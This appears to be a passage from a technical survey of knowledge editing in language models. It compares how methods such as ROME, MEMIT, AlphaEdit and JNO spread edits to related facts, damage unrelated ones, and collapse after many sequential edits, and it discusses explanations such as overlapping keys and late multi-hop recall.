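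Their other two predictors are less convincing. The first, which they call distortion, is the distance that the model's final vector for a fact moves, divided by the distance that the subject's vector moves. Distortion was higher for damaged facts in every model, but it comes close to measuring the damage itself, since an answer is more likely to change if the vector behind it moves further. The second is whether the fact's object lies in a crowded region of the model's internal space. Takahashi and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but it was reversed in one model and very weak in four others.

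### Facts with no visible link

Researchers have also looked for damage to facts that a person would never connect with the edit. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use "ripple effects" for unwanted changes of all kinds. They edited GPT-2 XL and then measured its perplexity on 30,319 triples from a public database. Perplexity rises when a model assigns a text lower probability.

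One study compared two ways of judging how close a fact is to the edit: counting the links between entities in the database, and comparing the model's internal vectors for the two facts. The database links were a poor guide to damage. After single ROME edits, average perplexity fell by 2.2 for facts one link away and rose by 4.7 for unconnected facts. With MEMIT the pattern reversed, and average perplexity rose by 0.6 for facts one link away and fell by 4.1 for unconnected ones.

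Internal similarity predicted the damage somewhat better, though the differences were small. ROME raised perplexity by 1.1 for the most similar facts and lowered it by 1.0 for dissimilar ones, while MEMIT raised it by 0.5 for the most similar facts and 0.3 for dissimilar ones. The most similar facts will also often be about the edited subject, so the experiment does not isolate damage to unrelated facts. Wang and colleagues accept this overlap because they regard damage to the same subject as one case of a general effect on anything nearby in the model's internal space.

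Their main result is that even the best editing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. They define a significant change as one more than two standard deviations above the average and report that the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, so only about 2% of facts would qualify. They also write that few facts change significantly after a single edit, which seems the safer conclusion. The damage grows as edits accumulate.

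Wang and colleagues repaired some of the damage by retraining the model on the facts most similar to the edit. Repairing the five most similar facts helped considerably, but repairing ten gave slightly worse overall results because each repair is another edit. In one example, a damaged fact outside the top five stayed wrong.

### A parallel from unlearning

Better evidence on how damage changes with distance comes from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of replacing it. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-8B to test eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They started from 584 topics in this area, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions. For example, the articles closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks include one on the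 anthrax bacterium, while more distant ones have little to do with the attacks.

They summarize the damage as a curve instead of a single score:

R(x) = average of U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′) over all topics c′ at distance x from the target

U is the accuracy on questions about a topic, and θ and θ′ are the model before and after unlearning. For all eight methods, R was largest near the target and shrank with distance, though the shape of the curve varied. Accuracy recovered smoothly with a method called ELM but stayed low at every distance with two others, TAR and GradDiff. Earlier evaluations had found only minimal losses for these methods on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, but an average over many subjects can hide serious damage to a few.

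The curves were almost identical on three other models, so the damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The EVOKE results are similar. In every model, MEMIT mainly damaged facts about the edited subject, and MEND mainly damaged facts about other subjects.

Like editing, unlearning also generalized poorly. Accuracy fell much further on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the same topics. The methods evidently suppressed answers to particular questions more than the underlying knowledge, and they still harmed neighbouring topics.

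The parallel with unlearning is limited, because unlearning targets a whole area of knowledge, so some loss near the target is intentional, whereas a factual edit should change one fact and its consequences. Distance in meaning also differs from the overlap of key vectors that matters for ROME. The year of Microsoft's founding and the career of Spike Hughes are at risk because of a name, even if they are far in meaning from the new answer.

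### Does better propagation cost more spillover?

An edit that spreads easily to the right facts might also spread to the wrong ones. There is good evidence of this trade-off for rewordings. When Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT extra rewordings of each new fact to learn from, its paraphrase score improved but its results on every other EVOKE test got worse. Their LTI method reduced spillover but also lowered paraphrase scores on GPT-J, from 99.3% to 96.3% for ROME and from 95.2% to 91.0% for MEMIT, which are small drops relative to the reduction in spillover.

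Rewordings only restate the edited fact, so these results do not settle the question for its consequences. Huang and colleagues measured both propagation and damage after single edits to GPT-J. For each edit, they listed some facts that should change with it and others about the same subject that should not. If the United States has a new president, for example, it also has a new First Lady, but its capital and currency stay the same.

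| Method | Facts that should change: updated | Facts that should stay: broken |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, an edit was about as likely to break a fact that should have stayed the same as to update one that should have changed. AlphaEdit updated more facts than MEMIT and also broke more, which is consistent with a trade-off. But GLAME, which uses a database of related facts when it makes an edit, updated the most facts and broke the fewest.

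AlphaEdit did the most damage, even though it is designed to protect old knowledge. Its projection probably cannot protect other facts about the edited subject, because they largely share the key whose output the edit has to change.

Huang and colleagues then designed a method, JNO (Joint Neighborhood Optimization), to pursue both goals at once. It chooses target vectors for the edited fact and its listed consequences together, by minimizing

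Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ∗ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and target vectors for fact i, oᵢ∗ is its new object, and α and β are fixed weights. The first term favours target vectors that produce the new answers. The second penalizes large changes to the layer's output, especially when dᵢ is high, meaning that the fact's key is close to the key of something that should stay the same. The third keeps the target vectors of two facts close when their keys are close, because one matrix cannot easily return very different outputs for similar inputs. The closeness of the keys is measured by sᵢⱼ. JNO also cancels an edit if its target vectors do not make the new answers likely enough.

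The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for 839 edits to popular subjects in RippleEdits, made in batches of ten.

| Method | Logical generalization | Multi-hop reasoning | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| JNO without the second term | 70.8 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 44.6 |
| JNO without the third term | 61.2 | 47.4 | 68.3 | 59.1 |

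Removing the term that protects other facts lowered preservation by 19 points and logical generalization slightly, from 72.1% to 70.8%. If propagation and preservation were simply opposed, the edits should have spread further. JNO's main weakness was efficacy, which was 96.2% compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit, largely because it cancelled 3.7% of the edits. When Huang and colleagues made it carry out every edit, efficacy rose to 98.9% and the method still beat AlphaEdit on all four measures in the table.

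JNO uses logical rules to list an edit's consequences beforehand and writes them into the weights along with the edit, so the model does not have to infer them. The competing methods received the same lists, so the comparison is fair, but the scores depend on the quality of those lists. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30% of the listed facts with irrelevant ones, logical generalization fell to 64.8% and preservation to 53.5%. They also point out that no finite list can guarantee the right answer for a fact it omits, because two edits could agree on every listed fact and still differ on that one.

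## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits?

A model needs many edits to stay current, and the damage from separate edits can add up. Researchers make these edits in a batch or in a sequence. In a batch, one calculation finds a change to the weights that fits all the new facts together. In a sequence, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one. Sequential editing is closer to practical use because news arrives over time, but it has proved much harder. Many experiments combine the two methods, for example by making 2,000 edits as 20 successive batches of 100.

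### Ten thousand edits in one batch

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in one batch, after removing edits that contradicted each other. They compared it with three other methods, including ROME, which had to make the edits one at a time.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
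| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

MEND left the model almost unchanged. ROME began to decline at 32 edits, and its final scores were at chance, which is 50% because each question compares two answers. Fine-tuning produced the new answers but ruined the model's ability to write varied text. MEMIT preserved that ability but lost about 10 points of specificity, compared with about one point after a single edit. On the stricter zsRE test, MEMIT scored 96.7% for efficacy and 89.7% for paraphrases after 10,000 edits.

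### Gradual and sudden forgetting in a sequence

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied CounterFact edits one at a time to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. As the edits accumulated, the researchers checked whether new edits still worked, how many earlier ones survived, and how well each model did on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

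With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but specificity fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit disabled the model. It lost almost all its earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and further edits stopped working. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the decline was similar but slower. The model broke down after about 1,400 edits and forgot about a third as many edited facts as with ROME.

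Gupta and colleagues linked both kinds of forgetting to the distance between the edited weights and their original values. Training adjusts all the layers together, so a layer that drifts too far produces outputs that later layers cannot use. With ROME, the sudden jump did not depend on earlier edits, since the same edit also disabled a fresh model. That edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. With MEMIT, the edit that broke the model was harmless when it came first, so the accumulated changes must have contributed.

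In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for such destructive edits by applying CounterFact edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. CounterFact has 21,919 records, so average scores had hidden these rare collapses.

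The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and cut its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 75% to 52%, where random guessing scores 50%. Specificity scores could miss such damage entirely. An edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of an Apple product called Motion raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275, yet the model got a perfect specificity score.

Yang and colleagues then collected the 107 distinct facts that had caused a collapse and applied them in sequence. With nearly every combination of method and model, the model collapsed within 60 edits. ROME and MEMIT kept perplexity stable on 107 ordinary facts, while MEND and fine-tuning failed on both sets.

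### A fault in ROME's code

For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the destructive edits mostly had subjects that were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code. The formula uses the key k∗, averaged over random openings, throughout. The code used k∗ in some places and k°, the key from the prompt without an opening, in others:

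L = (v∗ − Wk°) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk°)

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the two keys differ greatly in the cases that collapse. The denominator can then be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the earlier two-coordinate ROME example, the correct update has rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0). If k° were (1, −0.2) instead of (1, 1), the denominator would fall from 1.25 to 0.05, and the update would have rows (5, 20) and (6, 24). The new matrix would still return the exact target vector for k°, so the edit would succeed on its own prompt while corrupting the output for most other keys.

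The corrected version, r-ROME, uses k∗ everywhere. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, it scored 97.9% for efficacy, 96.2% for paraphrases and 59.5% for specificity, compared with 62.4%, 59.1% and 52.1% for the original code. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer collapsed, though they acknowledge that general performance still declines at scale. r-ROME's specificity was also lower than the 80.6% it scored when each edit was made to a fresh model. After the sequence, the right answer for a neighbouring subject was on average only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the edited object, down from 26 points with separate edits.

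Correcting the keys also left the difficult facts hard to edit. A similar fix, C-ROME, prevented the collapses, but the edited models often failed to give the new answers because the original prompt did not produce the averaged key. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised efficacy on these facts to between 91% and 100%. But generalization to paraphrases stayed between 17% and 33%, compared with 42% to 50% for other facts.

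### Loss of general abilities and safety behaviour

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on broader benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reading. They mainly edited Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, making one edit after another. With most methods, the models' scores fell within 20 edits. KN, which changes individual neurons, seriously damaged the models in fewer than ten edits, while PMET did little damage even after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Versions trained to follow instructions generally declined more slowly.

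The study also ranks MEND among the methods that best preserve general abilities. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that MEND ruined Llama-2-7B within 107 edits. Li and colleagues did not focus on whether the edits worked, and a method can preserve a model's abilities by changing very little.

To study the effect of model size, they edited six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, up to 100 times. Larger models declined more slowly with ROME, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT. The broad conclusion that larger models have fewer side effects therefore rests on only one of the two methods. Scores on some tests also had little room to fall. In the MEMIT runs, MMLU scores were between about 25% and 28%, and random guessing scores 25%.

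Li and colleagues measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, where the model classifies statements as toxic or harmless. With most methods, scores fell after a few dozen edits, even in models trained to follow instructions. But many scores rose again at 100 edits, perhaps because the models were by then too badly disrupted for the scores to mean much.

Neither test measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The researchers also found that editing reduced different abilities about equally. Their results are good evidence that general damage extends to safety-related tasks, but don't show that safety training is especially fragile.

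### Why the changes accumulate

Sequential editing need not do more damage than a batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived a way to make edits one at a time and end with the same matrix as a single batch. Let Δ be the total change from earlier edits, k the new fact's key, and r the gap between its target vector and the original matrix's output. With old and new facts weighted equally, their update simplifies to

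Δ_new = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

where A is the sum of kkᵀ over all the preserved keys and all the edited keys so far. The term Δk corrects for what earlier edits have already done to the output for the new key. AlphaEdit and similar methods include the earlier keys in A but omit this correction. MEMIT, when run in sequence, omits both.

These omissions affect how fast the weights can grow. With sequential MEMIT, A stays about the same size, so each edit can add as much as the last, and the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. If A includes the earlier keys, it grows with t, and each new edit adds less, roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the total change can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of t. For the batch solution, the bound on the total change does not depend on t.

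These are worst-case bounds, and they assume that the keys and gaps stay limited in size. Liu and colleagues note that this assumption can fail as a model nears collapse.

In experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit lasted much longer than MEMIT, but both had failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time. MEMIT did much better in the negation experiments described earlier, where researchers made edits in batches of 100 and protected the previous ones.

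The table shows the results when Liu and colleagues applied the new update to MEMIT and edited Qwen3-8B one fact at a time. An edit counts toward efficacy here only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

| Test set and number of edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact, 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
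| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| zsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

The model kept most of its edits and nearly all its general knowledge, a large improvement on the collapses of 2024. But the new facts carried over to only about half of the CounterFact rewordings. The specificity scores are hard to interpret without a score for the unedited model, though they were already low after 1,000 edits. The match with batch editing is exact only when the edited layers do not affect each other's keys and targets, but in standard MEMIT they do.

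### How many edits current methods sustain

Several other methods limit how edits change the weights. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracks the growth of the edited weights in three models and tests a direct constraint on the size of those weights. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly. Repeated edits disrupt these directions, so the researchers developed a method called REVIVE to protect them and tested it with up to 20,000 edits.

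*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced RLEdit, which made 15,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) extended RLEdit and a similar method, UltraEdit, to 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a normalization step that both methods use, edits worked better when other edits had preceded them, the reverse of the usual pattern.

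Another approach is to store the edits in added memory. *MEMOIR* (2025) introduces one such method and compares it with others after 15,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3, as the table shows.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| WISE | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| GRACE | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 87% | 78% | 98% |

By the standard measures, which are lenient, the best methods can sustain between 10,000 and 20,000 short factual edits on models with about 8 billion weights. In the QAEdit tests, where models wrote their own answers, few edits worked after a sequence of 1,000, but those tests did not include most of these newer methods.

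The limits are also much lower for other kinds of edit. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reported that its method, MOSE, preserved general abilities over long sequences of factual edits, with tests of up to 4,000. When *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on edits written as free text instead of triples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost much of its accuracy on three language tasks by 200 edits and nearly all of it by 500. With the ManiEdit method, the model stayed within about two percentage points of the unedited model through all 500 edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studied repeated edits to the same subject. With its method, RoSE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.3% on following instructions after 20 edits, but 59.2% after 40.

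### Contradictions as updates grow

Even a model that retains its edits and general abilities may give contradictory answers. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, using up to 10,000 training samples at a time. They asked multiple-choice questions about each relation in both directions, such as which country Paris is the capital of and what the capital of France is.

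As the number of samples grew, answers to the direct questions first moved toward the new facts, then levelled off or got worse. Answers to the reversed questions mostly stayed with the old facts. Luo and colleagues call this a consistency collapse and argue that it begins when the amount of new data exceeds the model's capacity. A simpler explanation is that edits seldom change the answers to reversed questions. TAXI found this with single edits, where capacity cannot be the problem.

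Open-ended answers showed contradictions between new and related knowledge in 30% of cases and unwanted changes to related facts in 35%. Larger models needed more samples before they changed, but then preserved unrelated knowledge better. Some apparent successes are weak. On Llama-3-8B, ten samples brought AlphaEdit's accuracy on the edited subject area to 25%, compared with 16.7% for LoRA fine-tuning, but guessing among four options would also give 25%.

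### Half a million real updates

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared editing with simpler alternatives at a realistic scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Many of the changes add older or obscure facts, such as who taught Omar Khayyám, so the benchmark tests learning new facts as well as replacing old ones. Before any update, five models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered about 18% of the questions correctly.

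ROME, MEMIT and r-ROME, a version of ROME with corrected code, all collapsed within the first few hundred updates to Llama-2-7B. WISE did not collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model. The study predates most methods that now reach 10,000 edits or more.

Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA did better, working well for about the first 100,000 updates before accuracy fell to its original level or below. Thede and colleagues prevented the decline by averaging the new weights with the earlier ones after each of the eight rounds of updates, with the new weights counting for 25%. This version learned more slowly at first but kept learning new facts through all the updates, with little forgetting.

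Retrieval worked best. It stores the new facts outside the model and adds to the prompt the two entries most similar to the question. Accuracy was almost perfect on the original questions, which the system had stored with their answers, but fell to 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions written in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer.

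But retrieval barely improved answers to multi-hop questions. For example, a question about the company behind the podcast's namesake requires knowing that the podcast was named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the second fact. The system found both facts for only about 10% of multi-hop questions, and even when it did, the models struggled to combine them.

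## Why do edits fail in these ways?

Retrieval avoids most of this damage because it does not change the weights. Researchers have offered several explanations for why edits to the weights seldom reach related facts and often disturb others. The evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than ten billion weights. Many of the explanations are compatible, but researchers disagree about whether an edit replaces the old fact or only hides it.

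### Overlapping keys

The ROME formula guarantees the new output for one key vector, and it passes part of the change on to every key that overlaps with that one. Take the simplest case, in which C is the identity matrix, so ROME treats all directions among the keys alike. Let the edited subject have the key k∗ = (1, 0) and another subject the key k = (0.8, 0.6). The output for the other subject then shifts by

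(k∗ᵀk / k∗ᵀk∗)(v∗ − Wk∗) = 0.8 (v∗ − Wk∗)

which is 80% of the change intended for the first subject. If W is also the identity and the target vector is (1, 2), the edit moves the output for (1, 0) by (0, 2), as it should, and the output for (0.8, 0.6) by (0, 1.6). The output for a key at a right angle to k∗, such as (0, 1), stays the same.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues measured how much real keys overlap. For a general C, the share of the change that spreads from an edited key to another key is the ratio that Verma and colleagues calculated for translations of a name. Hu and colleagues call it p. It was too low for translations, but it should be zero for unrelated subjects. It cannot be zero for every pair of them, because a model has to represent far more subjects than a layer has dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, only three vectors can all be at right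 angles to each other, so a model that represents six subjects must use directions that overlap a little. This arrangement is called superposition.

Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in 11 models with up to 13 billion weights, and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. An edit should therefore have little effect on most other subjects and a large effect on a few. Within each family of models, the larger ones had less overlap.

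In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, probably because the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so at the last token of a name, the first feed-forward part receives only that token. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that the model treats the names in each pair as closely related, so that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. But ROME edits a later layer, where the vector can represent the whole name.

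Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why models fail after many edits, since the shifts from separate edits add up. However, the shifts partly cancel because the overlaps average about zero, and the derivation applies to ROME's formula, not to every possible edit. In the example above, a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, −1.67) gives (1, 2) for the edited key and still returns the original output for (0.8, 0.6), but it moves the output for (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, −1.67). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leave more room for such compensation. The corrected update that Liu and colleagues derived kept more than 90% of 10,000 edits in Qwen3-8B, whose keys presumably overlap like those of other models, so the amount of interference that builds up from overlap depends on the editing method.

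### The name as a shortcut

Two questions that begin with the same subject's name have identical keys, so an edit for one also applies to the other. After an edit that changes Spike Hughes's origin to Philadelphia, whether the model still identifies him as a musician depends on what else the target vector contains. That vector is optimized mainly to produce the new answer, so it can either represent a person from Philadelphia or simply make "Philadelphia" likely whenever the name appears. Ye and colleagues argue that MEMIT often finds the second kind of vector, which fits its many errors on other questions about the edited subject.

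The shortcut also explains why some edits work in only one direction, but not why edited models gave good answers in chat. A model that had only learned to answer "Philadelphia" whenever it saw Hughes's name would also answer "Philadelphia" when asked for a famous food from his home city. ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B got full marks on more than half of such questions, so at least some target vectors must contain usable information about where he comes from.

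### Recall in layers that the edit does not reach

Edits can also fail when a question leads to the edited subject without naming it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

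Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how unedited models answer such questions in *Hopping Too Late*. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The researchers took an internal vector from the middle of this computation and inserted it into a separate prompt that encourages the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model then wrote about Lennon, they concluded that the vector already encoded him. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since these need no reasoning.

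Across six models, Biran and colleagues found the intermediate answer at the word "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. When Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5. When it failed despite knowing both facts, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues suspect that in such failures the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could supply his wife's name. The delay in finding the intermediate answer appeared in only four of the six models.

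To test the idea, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the computation continue from there. This produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token. The scoring was generous, because they tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. They also expect that models have other routes to the answer.

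Zhang and colleagues did not edit any models, but their account has a clear implication for edits. They studied GPT-J using two-hop questions from MQuAKE, converting the vector at the last token into word probabilities after each layer. In questions like the one about Picasso, evidence of the unnamed subject, Spain, peaked at layers 15 to 17, and evidence of the answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. Direct questions about Spain did not show this earlier peak for the subject. When the researchers removed evidence of the unnamed subject from the vector at layers 17 to 19, the probability of the right answer fell. Removing an unrelated word did not have this effect.

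MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Suppose it edits the capital of Spain, and a question requires the model to work out the country before recalling its capital. By the time the model represents "Spain" at the last token, the computation has already passed the edited layers, and the later layers still store Madrid as the capital. Questions in which the edited fact comes second should therefore be harder than those in which it comes first. The results on RippleEdits support this only in part, since the order made a large difference for Llama-3-8B but almost none for ROME on GPT-2.

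Zhang and colleagues designed IFMET, a method that makes a second edit in the deeper layers. It adds a step before each edited fact to form a two-hop prompt, then uses that prompt to calculate the second edit. They report that this substantially improves multi-hop answers. The improvement supports their account, but the depth of the edit may not be the only cause, because the second edit is also calculated from the same kind of question that the test uses. Having the model write out the intermediate step should solve the same problem without a second edit.

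### Is a fact best edited where the model stores it?

IFMET, like ROME, assumes that a fact should be edited where the model recalls it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Meng and colleagues had chosen ROME's layer by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for facts whose strongest tracing effect is in that layer.

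The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then made ROME edits at nine different layers and scored each edit by

(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P and P′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

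At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects edits failing in the last layer, and tracing had little other variation to explain. But the result held up in tests where success could vary more. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, other editing methods, and scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. They also changed the task, for example to erasing or strengthening a fact. Even when they added noise to the subject, as tracing does, the trace explained only about 3% more of the variation.

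Tracing still helped show that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But the experiment undermines the idea that a successful edit shows where the old fact was stored. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit in one layer can override information from earlier or later layers.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal for an edit's consequences even if it hardly matters for the direct answer, so the results from Hase and colleagues fit the account of late recall better than they might seem to. Hase and colleagues scored direct prompts and simple rewordings, in which the subject's name passes through every layer, so a change in almost any layer can take effect. In the question about Picasso, Spain emerges only halfway through the model, too late for an edit in an early layer to act on it.

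### Similar gradients and similar representations

Several studies have tried to predict which facts will change together. Qin and colleagues used the gradient of each fact, which shows how its probability would respond to a small change in each weight. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

The edited fact is x and a related fact is y, each with a question q and an answer a. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the probability of the answer a_y by about ∇P(a_y | q_y) · Δθ. An edit that moves the weights along the gradient for x therefore raises the probability of a_y only to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Two logically equivalent facts may have almost unrelated gradients.

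The correlation between GradSim and the success of ripple effects reached 0.85 on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. The data points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each.

The measure also fits some odder errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, the models tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The gradient for that answer was much closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradients for Chinese and English versions of the same fact had a similarity near zero, which fits the weak transfer between the two languages. Qin and colleagues associate all the failures they found with low similarity, but changes follow the gradients whether or not they make sense. A statement and its negation had very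 high similarity, which is why an edit to one also raised the probability of the other.

GradSim did not correlate significantly with changes to facts that should have stayed the same. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked for a better predictor of this damage. Their measure, CLaRE, compares two facts' internal vectors at the last subject token, in the deepest layer that causal tracing identifies. It needs no gradients, so it takes much less computation. For each of three models, they measured how much an edit changed the model's predictions about a control fact, using 1,000 pairs of edited and control facts. The table gives the range of rank correlations across five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

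| Model | Change in probability of the original answer: GradSim | Change in probability of the original answer: CLaRE | Change in scores for all possible next tokens: GradSim | Change in scores for all possible next tokens: CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

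GradSim does better here than in the test by Qin and colleagues, perhaps because Baser and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. They also chose pairs to cover a wide range of damage, which may have made their correlations higher than random pairs would give. In a separate comparison of layers on the same pairs, the Llama-3 correlations for CLaRE were only 0.62 to 0.71, so the size of CLaRE's advantage is uncertain.

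Baser and colleagues then used CLaRE to map 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. The researchers did not edit every fact on the map to see what changed, so these figures only indicate where damage is likely.

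CLaRE and the overlap of key vectors both measure how similarly the model represents two subjects before the edit, but only ROME adjusts for C. Neither GradSim nor CLaRE establishes a cause, as both papers acknowledge. The ROME formula does provide a causal explanation for overlapping keys, at least within the edited layer.

### Damage to the shape of stored knowledge

Pairwise similarity leaves out any larger pattern among the facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) made such a pattern easy to see by building an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. In each order, every entity has eight relations, which give its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, and the model's internal vectors for the entities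 also formed rings.

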